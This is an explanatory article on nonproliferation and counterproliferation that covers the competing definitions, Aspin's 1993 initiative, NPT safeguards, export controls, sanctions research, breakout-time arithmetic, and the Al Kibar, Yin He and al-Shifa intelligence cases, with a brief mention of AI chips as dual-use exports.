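# Counterproliferation and nonproliferation: stopping the spread of dangerous military technologies, and whether the same tools fit AI

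## What nonproliferation and counterproliferation mean

Proliferation is the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and of related missiles, materials and know-how, to states and groups that do not yet have them. Nonproliferation, the older term for government efforts against it, covers the treaties, inspections, export controls and security guarantees that give countries reasons and obligations not to acquire such weapons. Counterproliferation, a term the United States government made prominent in 1993, usually means more direct action against a particular weapons programme or its suppliers, from arrests to air strikes. Many officials also use the term for protecting soldiers and civilians against weapons that have already spread.

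Treaty inspections and ship seizures illustrate the difference. When an inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visits a nuclear plant, the government that owns it has declared the plant and agreed to the inspection. In October 2003 the United States and its partners acted without Libya's consent. They had a merchant ship, the BBC China, diverted to Italy and seized its cargo of gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Pakistani smuggler A.Q. Khan was sending them to a secret Libyan weapons programme, as Ford (2018) recounts in *Nonproliferation with Attitude*. Fischer (2014) points out in *Counterproliferation* that inspection depends on the cooperation of the state under suspicion, and that Iraq managed to hide a nuclear programme from inspectors. Seizing a shipment doesn't require that cooperation, but it does require knowing which ship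 to stop.

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons; the American military has sometimes added radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A dual-use item is a good or technology with both civilian and military uses. Computers are the standard example. Les Aspin, the American defence secretary in 1993, said that weapons designers in the 1960s had developed most of the country's thermonuclear weapons on "super computers" no more powerful than a laptop that anyone could by then order from a catalogue. A government that wants to keep such goods from weapons makers has to do so without severely restricting ordinary trade.

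### Four ways of drawing the line

The US government had issued at least two definitions of counterproliferation by the time Christopher Ford, then the Assistant Secretary of State responsible for nonproliferation, told a Washington audience that the term had no official definition. Neither matches Ford's own, which treats counterproliferation as the part of nonproliferation he called "nonpro with attitude". In his usage, ordinary nonproliferation builds up the laws, licensing offices and habits of enforcement that make dangerous technology harder for anyone to obtain. Counterproliferation targets a particular transfer and the brokers, shippers and financiers who arranged it.

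Michael Nacht, a public policy scholar at Berkeley, distinguished nonproliferation from counterproliferation by timing, in a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *U.S. Counterproliferation Policy* (2005). Efforts to dissuade a state or group from acquiring WMD are nonproliferation, and efforts to make it give them up once it has them are counterproliferation. Nacht compared the pair to deterrence and compellence, a distinction that the strategist Thomas Schelling made familiar. Deterrence persuades an opponent not to start something, while compellence makes the opponent stop or undo it. Compellence is harder than deterrence, and Nacht thought counterproliferation was likewise harder than nonproliferation. Applied strictly, however, his definition would count bombing a half-built weapons plant as nonproliferation, which is not how most people use the word.

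In a memo of 18 February 1994, the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), who coordinate policy for the president, used "nonproliferation" for the whole policy, with tools that included intelligence, diplomacy, export controls and even "the application of military force". They used "counterproliferation" for the Pentagon's share of that policy, with particular responsibility for protecting American forces and interests against an opponent who already had WMD or missiles. Henry Sokolski quotes the memo in a 2001 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

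The two terms are usually distinguished by the tools they cover. Nonproliferation relies on diplomacy, law and administration, while counterproliferation relies on intelligence, law enforcement and sometimes military force. This distinction is not applied strictly. Fischer, who calls counterproliferation "a nebulous term", also discusses treaties, export controls and inspections under it, which makes nonproliferation a part of counterproliferation, whereas the NSC staff treated counterproliferation as a part of nonproliferation.

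The cargo of the BBC China and a soldier's chemical suit make useful test cases, because the definitions sort them differently.

| Definition | What divides the terms | Seizing centrifuges bound for Libya | Chemical suits for troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nacht | Before or after acquisition | Nonproliferation | Counterproliferation |
| Ford | General barriers or particular transfers | Counterproliferation | Neither |
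| NSC staff, 1994 | Whole policy or the Pentagon's share | Nonproliferation | Counterproliferation |
| Common usage | Type of tool | Counterproliferation | Usually counterproliferation |

Definitions also differ on which weapons count. Fischer found that the Oxford dictionary confined counterproliferation to nuclear weapons and the CIA to WMD, while the FBI and the immigration and customs agency (ICE) also included other military technology. Ford included advanced conventional weapons. The NSC staff included only WMD and the missiles that deliver them, which conveniently kept American sales of conventional arms and dual-use goods to friendly countries out of the argument. Sokolski thought this was a mistake because it left out cruise missiles with conventional warheads, small submarines and crude information warfare, the threats against which he expected military countermeasures and targeted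 export controls to work best. The omission matters more now because an AI chip is a dual-use item and not part of a WMD, so the NSC staff's 1994 definition would probably exclude it.

### Aspin's initiative and its budget

Counterproliferation became a policy because of the 1991 Gulf War. After the United States and its allies easily beat Iraq, they learned that its nuclear programme was far larger than American intelligence had known and that the bombing had failed to destroy its chemical and biological work. Critics also blamed American export controls for letting Iraq buy advanced technology. In the summer of 1992 Pentagon officials proposed a new post, a deputy under secretary for counterproliferation. By Sokolski's account, they drew up hundreds of briefing charts on what the word might mean and used none of them, and an election-year freeze on new offices then stopped the plan.

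Aspin, President Clinton's first defence secretary, took it up again. On 7 December 1993 he announced a Defense Counterproliferation Initiative in a speech to the National Academy of Sciences, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Counterproliferation Initiative* (1993). He said the essential change was "adding the task of protection to the task of prevention". He argued that denying materials and know-how to would-be proliferators would no longer be enough. The Soviet collapse had left nuclear weapons on the territory of four states instead of one, along with weapons experts who might hire themselves out, and more countries could now make at home what they had once needed to import. He also thought a weak state might now use a handful of nuclear weapons to offset American conventional strength, much as the United States had relied on its own to offset larger Soviet conventional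 forces in Europe during the Cold War.

The initiative had five elements:

- a new military mission, by order of the president;
- new equipment, such as non-nuclear munitions for buried targets, better means of finding mobile missiles, and defences against shorter-range missiles;
- plans for fighting an opponent armed with WMD;
- intelligence useful to commanders as well as diplomats;
- joint work with allies.

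Aspin insisted that prevention remained "our preeminent goal", but many listeners heard a plan for pre-emptive attack. Ashton Carter, whom Aspin put in charge of the work, had recently published an essay on the intelligence needed to plan an air strike on a country close to its first bomb. Arms controllers concluded that the Pentagon was giving up on diplomacy. The State Department thought the Pentagon was trying to take over its work. As Williams recounts in *DOD's Counterproliferation Initiative*, it turned to an ally on the NSC staff, Daniel Poneman, who issued the definitions of February 1994. The definitions are oddly structured because they settled, in State's favor, which department was senior.

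In May 1994 John Deutch, the deputy defence secretary, asked the armed services to find $400 million a year for 14 programmes that his staff judged short of funds, including radars to detect underground command centres and systems to catch mobile missile launchers before they fired. After months of review the services had earmarked no more than $80 million, according to Sokolski; Williams gives $60–80 million. Judging the services against the full $400 million is a little unfair, because only $230 million of the shortfall belonged to the Defense Department, and the rest to the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department. Sokolski, who gives this breakdown, also records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, covered about a third of the Defense Department's share. The White House itself requested only $164 million.

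The services were reluctant because Clinton was cutting the defence budget, civilians had designed the initiative with little consultation, and some officers disliked the idea of striking before a war had begun. Williams, who worked with the House Armed Services Committee, agreed with them about cost and thought Aspin was wrong to start with hardware. He wanted the military first to work out what a biological attack would do to a port or an airfield, and how often troops should train in protective gear. He also repeats, without vouching for it, a story about a high-level war game in which the generals got up and ended the game after somebody used a nuclear weapon.

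In 1996 Aspin's successor, William Perry, abolished the posts of assistant secretary and deputy assistant secretary for counterproliferation. By 2000 a single directorate remained, and its most public task was to coordinate meetings with NATO and other countries. In 1996 the Department of Defense still listed preventing acquisition as the first of the initiative's four objectives, ahead of rolling back programmes, deterring use and preparing forces to fight. In practice, only the work of preparing forces to fight survived. The department spent most of the equipment money on protection against chemical and biological agents, and in 1999 it announced about $1 billion over five years to make up for what it had neglected.

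Sokolski blames the failure on more than budgets. He argues that governments fear long-range missiles and nuclear weapons because no good military answer to them exists, so a programme meant to provide one was based on a misunderstanding of the problem. The 1998 strikes on Sudan and Iraq, the two largest operations of the period, gave no evidence against his view. His argument is persuasive against trying to solve proliferation by attack, but it is much weaker against protection, which was never meant to eliminate the weapons.

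### The American strategies of 2002 and 2006

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration emphasized counterproliferation more than Clinton's had. The White House's *National Strategy to Combat Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) has three "pillars". On paper, counterproliferation combats the use of WMD, nonproliferation stops states and terrorists from acquiring them, and consequence management is the response after an attack.

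The American strategy's headings divide measures by purpose, but the White House sorted the measures under them mostly by tool, which brings the strategy close to common usage. It put interdiction, the stopping of shipments, under counterproliferation, although stopping a shipment prevents acquisition. Counterproliferation also included deterrence, missile defence and, "in appropriate cases", pre-emptive measures to destroy an enemy's weapons before use. Nonproliferation covered treaties, export controls, sanctions and help in securing old Soviet stocks.

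In February 2006, a little over three years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *National Military Strategy to Combat Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2006) turned the pillars into eight missions for the armed forces:

- Offensive operations: attacks on an enemy's WMD, delivery systems and facilities, with conventional or nuclear weapons or by means such as information operations.
- Elimination: sending forces into hostile or uncertain territory to find, secure and dismantle a programme, for instance where bombing would put civilians at too much risk.
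- Interdiction: stopping weapons, dual-use goods and expertise on their way to a buyer, in peacetime as well as in war.
- Active defence: destroying or diverting a weapon on its way to the target, chiefly by missile and air defence.
- Passive defence: sensors, protective gear and training that let troops survive and keep working in a contaminated area.
- Consequence management: helping to limit the damage and restore essential services after an attack, at home or abroad.
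- Security cooperation: building up the ability of allies and partners to do all of this themselves.
- Threat reduction cooperation: securing or dismantling another state's weapons with that state's consent.

The last of these has perhaps the clearest results. Fischer cites the Pentagon's figure of more than 7,500 nuclear warheads deactivated under the Nunn-Lugar programme, which Congress set up to deal with the Soviet arsenal. Most people would call that nonproliferation, whether or not soldiers were involved. Active defence, passive defence and consequence management are at the other end of the range because they matter only once prevention has failed. They are more exact names for what Aspin called "protection".

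The Joint Chiefs acknowledged that, for everything on the list, commanders would have to plan and make decisions with limited or incomplete intelligence. In June 2014 the Department of Defense replaced the 2006 document with its *Strategy for Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which stated the aims more simply: hostile actors should not possess WMD, WMD should not be used, and any use should have the smallest possible effects.

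### Who does the work

Many American agencies share this work, and in 1999 Senator Arlen Specter counted 96 with a role in counterproliferation. The State Department leads the diplomacy. According to Ford, in 2018 it chaired four interagency working groups that had reviewed suspicious transfers since the 1990s, one each for nuclear technology, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and conventional arms. The Commerce and Treasury departments can penalise companies and individuals who supply a weapons programme, and Treasury can freeze their property. The FBI and ICE investigate smuggling cases. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, describes the Defense Threat Reduction Agency as its only organisation devoted solely to countering WMD and emerging threats.

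For two decades the National Counterproliferation Center also coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on proliferation, though it never commanded them. Congress provided for the centre in December 2004 and added biological threats to its duties and name in 2022. Fischer asked in 2014 whether there was "a sheriff in charge" and answered "somewhat". In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced the centre's end as part of a plan to cut her office's staff by nearly half. In a fact sheet, her office (ODNI) wrote of "refocusing" the centre's functions. Officials told ABC News that the centre would dissolve and that a directorate inside ODNI and the National Intelligence Council would take over its work (6abc, *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*).

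Congress then wrote the closure into law with an act of 18 December 2025, which gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to terminate the centre. The amended statute, set out in Counsel Stack's *National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center*, leaves the centre's duties with the director but softens the wording. The centre's purpose had been to "prevent and halt" the spread of WMD, whereas the director is to "support efforts to" do so. Congress also deleted the clause that made the head of the centre the principal coordinator of intelligence on the subject. The work continues, but the director must now divide attention between it and the office's other duties.

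International bodies work mostly on nonproliferation. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical ones. Groups of supplier countries, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, agree on which goods need an export licence. The nearest thing to an international arrangement for counterproliferation is the Proliferation Security Initiative, a partnership with no secretariat or formal members that aims to stop shipments.

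### The definitions used from here on

From here on, nonproliferation means keeping dangerous weapons from spreading through agreements, inspections, export controls and incentives. Counterproliferation means acting against particular weapons programmes, transfers and suppliers through intelligence, law enforcement, sanctions, sabotage or force, and defending against weapons that have spread. These definitions follow the common division by tool, with Ford's emphasis on particular targets and Aspin's on protection. They don't depend on which department does the work or whether the opponent already has a weapon. Some policies still fall under both, most importantly export control. Requiring a company to have a licence to sell centrifuge parts abroad is nonproliferation, while arresting a broker who ships them without one is counterproliferation.

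## When treaties, inspections and export controls are enough

Nonproliferation policies restrict the supply of weapons materials and equipment, and reduce demand by giving other governments reasons not to want the weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, does some of both.

### The treaty and its inspectors

The NPT is a bargain between two groups of states. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised not to help others acquire one and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All the other members promised never to acquire one and to accept inspections, and in return they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. A member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme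 interests, so a state could build a nuclear industry while a member and then leave.

The IAEA uses safeguards, a system of accounting and inspections, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material. Inspectors then compare these records with the material itself, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. According to agency figures in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, used nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

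This sort of accounting can catch a government that takes uranium from a declared plant, but it is much weaker against one that builds a second plant without declaring it. After Iraq's secret programme came to light in 1991, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force, of which 144 also had an Additional Protocol.

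The IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use, only if the state has both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. A 2026 European Union statement to the agency's board put the number of states with that conclusion at 75. The agency was still evaluating another 63, and until it finishes, it can confirm only that the material those states have declared remains in peaceful use. According to the IAEA, another 45 states had comprehensive agreements but no protocol in 2024.

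### Export controls and Resolution 1540

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by founding the Nuclear Suppliers Group to draw up common export control lists for nuclear goods. The Australia Group has similar lists for chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime has them for missiles.

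Each member of these groups writes the lists into its own law and issues its own licences. A company that wants to export a listed item must tell officials what the item is, who will receive it and what the buyer will do with it. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also tell one another about refusals, so that a buyer refused by one country can't simply order from another. The United States uses the same kind of licensing for advanced AI chips.

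Exporters lose sales because of licensing, which concerns their governments. President Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that there was "pressure always to dilute" the list of strategic goods that Western countries withheld from the Communist bloc, because many allies depended on trade.

A supplier group's rules also bind only its members, and the A.Q. Khan network exploited countries with weak controls. In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member, including those outside the NPT, to outlaw WMD work by terrorists and other non-state actors, secure sensitive materials and control their export. A Council committee reviews governments' reports on their laws, but it has no penalty for a government that passes a good law and never enforces it.

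### Guarantees and the threat of sanctions

The United States gives its allies less reason to build nuclear weapons by promising to defend them, in some cases with its own. It can also threaten to withdraw troops, aid or trade from a country that starts a weapons programme. The Arms Control Association's *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* describes one author's view that a mixture of penalties and incentives influenced West Germany's decision to join the NPT in 1969.

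These promises depend on American power and reliability. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that US nonproliferation policy is becoming less effective because the balance of power has shifted against Washington, American politics has polarised, and other countries see the United States as less legitimate.

### Enrichment and breakout time

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which comes from reactors, or highly enriched uranium. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, and weapons designers usually want about 90%.

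A gas centrifuge separates the two by spinning uranium in the form of a gas. The heavier atoms move towards the wall, and pipes draw off the gas nearer the middle, which contains a little more uranium-235. exportcontrols.info's *What is a Gas Centrifuge?* explains that one machine has only a small effect, so engineers link many of them into a "cascade".

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4% uranium-235, a plant has to remove 825 of the other atoms, leaving 7 in 175. Going from 4% to 20% means removing another 140, and going from 20% to 90% means removing only 27 more.

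Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

effort = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. If a plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste, making 4% fuel takes about three-quarters of the effort needed to make weapons uranium, and enriching to 20% takes just over nine-tenths. A stock of reactor fuel is therefore closer to bomb material than one would expect from its percentage of uranium-235.

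Breakout time is the time a state needs to produce enough material for one bomb. It depends on how much uranium the state has, how enriched that uranium is, and how fast its centrifuges can enrich it further. The usual benchmark is the IAEA's "significant quantity", the amount above which the agency can't exclude the possibility of a bomb. The agency's safeguards glossary sets it at 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium.

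After breakout, a state still has to build the weapon. The agency estimates that turning compounds of highly enriched uranium into metal parts takes another one to three weeks, assuming the state has already built the factories and tested the bomb's other components.

### The record since 1963

At a press conference in March 1963, Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing 15, 20 or 25. Today there are nine, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026): the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

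The gap between the 25 nuclear-armed states Kennedy warned of and today's nine is weaker evidence for the Non-Proliferation Treaty than it looks. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban, and he described what might happen "unless we are successful". Nobody can observe how many states would have built bombs without the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Individual cases of countries giving up nuclear weapons or weapons programmes are more informative. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent Russia the Soviet warheads that had worried Aspin. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned weapons programmes under American pressure. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, but this came two months after the seizure of the BBC China, so it can't be counted as a success for nonproliferation alone.

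Iraq before 1991, where both inspections and export controls failed, is the standard case of failed detection. It belonged to the NPT and admitted inspectors to its declared sites while it worked on enrichment elsewhere. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* dates Iraq's centrifuge programme to 1987. The Iraqis began with an old, inefficient design from the United States, and by early 1988 they were struggling to make the parts and run test machines. They then got help from a foreign company, H+H. One of its owners maintains that the help began piecemeal.

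Inspectors did their job in North Korea, finding evidence in 1992 that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. A 1994 deal with the United States, the Agreed Framework, then froze its plutonium programme for eight years. The deal collapsed after the United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits and North Korea started a secret enrichment programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Other governments had more than a decade of warning but never found a response that was both effective and acceptable to them.

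### If the technology is easy, why are there only nine?

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, thinks export controls get too much credit. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argued that nearly all states can now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries and used declassified American and British government studies. He also found that a secret centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect.

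Kemp told MIT News in *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research programme is still hard, and he named Libya and possibly Iraq as countries whose own institutions had held them back. He concedes that technology controls make such problems worse. Export controls are therefore still useful, but for the narrower purpose of slowing badly managed programmes. Iraq's troubles in 1988 fit this well.

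Most of the countries that learned to make centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp thinks they were content with having the option to build one, and preferred good economic and security relations to an arsenal they didn't urgently need. He wants governments to work on the motives instead, by reducing the threats that make states want nuclear weapons and the prestige of having them.

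Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, has evidence that one kind of pressure on motives works. Four reviewers debate his book *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) with him in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*. Miller finds, though, that American sanctions stopped a weapons programme already under way in only three of 22 cases, or 14%. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

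Miller argues that those cases are a misleading sample. A leader who expects and fears sanctions won't start a programme, so no sanctions follow and nobody counts the case as a success. Most leaders who go ahead have decided that the bomb is worth the sanctions. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, compares this to judging speed limits by the drivers who get tickets and ignoring those who slowed down.

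In Miller's account, the threat of sanctions deters a country only if the threat is credible and the country depends on the United States for trade, aid or troops. Congress made the threat credible in the 1970s by passing laws that required penalties. Miller's earlier article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), links those laws to a fall in the rate at which states started nuclear weapons programmes. South Korea and Taiwan fit the theory because they started their programmes before the laws existed and had not expected punishment.

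The reviewers mostly accept this but raise two objections that matter for policy. Julia Macdonald points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from the same years as the sanctions laws, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Andrew Coe doubts Miller's further claim that rewards work less well than penalties. He says France and Pakistan ignored American inducements because they expected to receive them whatever they did.

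Miller later described a third condition. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, he argues that a threat deters only if the target can escape punishment by showing restraint. Iraq dismantled its WMD programmes after the 1991 war, yet the sanctions continued and the United States invaded in 2003. Muammar Qaddafi gave up Libya's programme, and eight years later a NATO air campaign helped to overthrow him. In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and restored sanctions despite evidence that Iran was complying. A government could reasonably conclude from these cases that giving up a weapons programme provides very little safety.

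### The 2026 review conference

NPT members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference, in New York, ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the final draft forward because he saw no consensus. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the Americans insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

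Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, thinks review conferences should stop focusing on single regional disputes, which also caused the 2015 and 2022 conferences to fail. The missing document doesn't change anyone's legal obligations, and IAEA inspectors don't need it to do their work. But the disagreements go well beyond one sentence about Iran. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the treaty.

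### When to move to counterproliferation

The cases above suggest five questions for a government that is deciding whether to go beyond nonproliferation.

| Question | Reason to stay with nonproliferation | Reason to consider counterproliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the item have few suppliers? | Yes, and they agree on licensing | No, or a broker is getting round them |
| Can outsiders see the programme? | Inspectors have regular access | Inspectors lack access, but intelligence has located a site or shipment |
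| Does warning time exceed response time? | Yes, with time to spare | No |
| What retaliation is likely? | War or attacks on allies | Little that the target could do |
| What would acting cost the treaty? | A member might expel inspectors or leave | The state has already done so |

Often only some of the conditions that make these tools effective are present. In 1994 North Korea was making plutonium in a reactor it had built itself, so export controls could do little. But American satellites could see the reactor, inspectors were still in the country, and a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery, so the United States negotiated.

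The answers to the last two questions also depend on the tool. Arresting a broker in a third country risks little retaliation and doesn't harm the treaty. Bombing a site that inspectors visit may end the inspections and convince other members that accepting safeguards doesn't protect them.

Warning time is the only item a government can calculate with some precision. Suppose a hypothetical country has about 750 kg of uranium enriched to 4%, enough for one bomb, and a declared plant that can do 23 separative work units a day. It needs about 1,380 units, by the formula above, to produce 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment, if the waste from this last stage contains at least as high a share of uranium-235 as natural uranium. Its breakout time is therefore 60 days, ignoring any delay in rearranging the pipes.

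Suppose inspectors come every 30 days and the diversion begins just after they leave. They need 10 days to confirm and report what they find, and the governments concerned need 14 days to agree on a response. If the country instead holds about 130 kg of uranium at 20%, it needs only about 430 units of work, and breakout takes 19 days.

| | 4% stock, monthly visits | 20% stock, monthly visits | 20% stock, daily visits |
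|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection interval | 30 days | 30 days | 1 day |
| Reporting | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Political decision | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Total | 54 days | 54 days | 25 days |
| Breakout time | 60 days | 19 days | 19 days |
| Margin | 6 days | −35 days | −6 days |

With the 20% stock, even daily inspections leave the decision six days late. Agreeing on a response in advance, or persuading the country to ship the stock abroad, would help far more than extra visits. The six-day margin in the first column is also tighter than it seems, because the response itself takes time. Sanctions can take months to hurt, so six days would be enough only for a response already prepared. The country would still need a week or more to turn its uranium into metal parts, but by then it could have moved the material out of the plant to a place that nobody was watching. If it enriched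 the uranium at a secret plant from the start, there would be no regular inspections, so the table would not apply.

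## Finding a hidden weapons programme

A secret enrichment plant has no seals, cameras or scheduled visits, so other governments have to find it with satellites, intercepted messages, informers and trade records. The work has roughly four steps. Analysts notice that a country is buying unusual equipment or hosting foreign specialists. They look for the site where the equipment is going, then try to judge its purpose. Finally, they collect the information that a particular action against it would require.

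In an essay on planning air strikes, quoted by Sokolski, Ashton Carter wrote that planning a strike on a country's facilities needs "entirely different types of collection and analysis" from learning that the country is acquiring material for a first bomb. Planners need details that a diplomat can do without when protesting about a weapons programme. They have to study the building and know the location and radar frequencies of the air defences around it. For cruise missiles, they also need contour maps, images of the target area and exact coordinates.

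### Syria's reactor at Al Kibar

In April 2008 American officials told reporters how they had identified a nuclear reactor in eastern Syria, which Israel had bombed seven months earlier. According to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), information acquired in 2001 pointed to cooperation between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrian officials. It also helped analysts make sense of older reports, and they concluded that the cooperation had probably begun by 1997. In 2002 North Koreans were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria and looking for a part for a gas-cooled reactor. By 2003 analysts thought the work was probably nuclear, but they didn't know what the two countries were building or where.

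In 2005 US intelligence analysts received indications that Syria and North Korea were working on a joint project in Syria's Dayr az Zawr region. They searched satellite images and found a large, unidentified building near the Euphrates, at a place they called Al Kibar. From above, it had none of the usual signs of a reactor, such as a heavy electricity supply, large ventilation equipment or a cooling system. The Syrians had added thin outer walls and a false roof, which hid an outline much like that of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon.

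The decisive evidence arrived in spring 2007 and included dozens of handheld photographs, taken inside and outside the building at different stages of construction. The officials would not tell reporters who had obtained them. Analysts first had to establish that the photographs showed this building. They matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to the satellite images, and traced a ventilation duct from a crawlspace inside to the window where it came out. The interior pictures showed a steel-lined reactor vessel, with vertical tubes for fuel and control rods arranged as at Yongbyon. Only North Korea had built this type of reactor in the previous 35 years.

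The analysts also considered innocent explanations. The site had no power lines, so it was not meant to generate electricity, and it had no fuel storage for an oil-fired plant. The water pipes didn't lead to fields or a treatment works. Syria already had facilities better suited to research. The analysts asked whether North Korea was building the reactor in Syria for its own use, and decided it was probably doing the work for cash.

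They told President Bush four things, with a separate level of confidence for each.

| Judgement | Confidence at the time of the strike | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building contained a reactor | High | Interior photographs matched to satellite images |
| North Korea and Syria were cooperating on nuclear work | High | A decade of contacts between nuclear officials |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, higher afterwards | A cargo transfer in 2006 and North Korean nuclear officials in the region |
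| Its plutonium was for weapons | Low | No other plausible use, but no sign of the rest of a weapons programme |

The low rating puzzled the reporters, because the officials said they believed the reactor was for weapons. To build a bomb, Syria would also have needed a weapon design and a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, and the Americans had found neither. They inferred that the reactor was for weapons because no other purpose made sense, and they used the low rating to warn the president how little direct evidence they had.

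By early August 2007 Syria had finished the pipeline and pump house that would cool the reactor. Satellites could not have seen any of the remaining steps needed to start it, though the officials expected weeks or months of testing. Washington considered diplomacy backed by a threat of force. Israel saw the reactor as a threat to its existence and bombed it on 6 September, before the Syrians had loaded any fuel. The American officials said they had shared intelligence with partners but had not provided what such a strike would require, which is an example of Carter's distinction.

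Syria denied that the building was a reactor, but its clean-up helped confirm that it was. Workers covered the ruin with tarpaulins and, on 10 October, blew up what remained. The demolition exposed heavy concrete structures where the analysts' computer model had placed the reactor vessel and heat exchangers.

This was a narrow success. Construction had begun in about 2001, and the Americans identified the reactor only months before it could have started operating. Without the photographs from inside, they would have had only a suspicious building and a list of North Korean visitors as evidence.

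### The Yin He and al-Shifa

In the summer of 1993, American intelligence reported that a Chinese container ship, the Yin He, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, recalled in an oral history that "we thought this was solid gold intelligence" (excerpted in van Heijst, 2018, *Spy vs. Spy*). Somebody asked whether the Chinese were setting a trap. The CIA worried that China would remove the evidence if Washington mentioned the ship, so diplomats first asked only whether Chinese law allowed such a sale, and named the ship after it had left China.

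Customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's manifest but couldn't open it, because there was no room between the containers. Before anyone had looked inside, Secretary of State Warren Christopher announced that the United States had "reliable information" of chemical weapons on board, as reported in The Independent's *US cargo threat*. The intelligence was only about ingredients for such weapons. When American, Chinese and Saudi officials opened the container at the Saudi port of Dammam, they found toys and ballpoint pens. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*, an inspection of all 600 containers found neither of the two alleged ingredients.

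Tkacik never learned whether China had planted the story or the right container had missed the ship. Afterwards, he said, Chinese officials used the Yin He case to dismiss other American complaints. Some of those complaints were justified. The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* lists people and front companies that the United States later sanctioned for supplying Iran with Chinese ingredients. Washington was right that the trade existed, but to stop a shipment it needed to know which ship carried the cargo, and it was wrong about the Yin He.

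The al-Shifa case is similar, but here the United States used cruise missiles. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in August 1998, President Clinton ordered strikes on camps in Afghanistan and on al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum. The main evidence against the plant was a soil sample from nearby that had tested positive for EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. The 9/11 Commission (2004) found that White House counterterrorism staff had also written that Osama bin Laden "almost certainly" had access to VX made at a plant in Sudan. Senior State Department officials thought they had received the same conclusion independently, but the two groups were probably relying on the same report.

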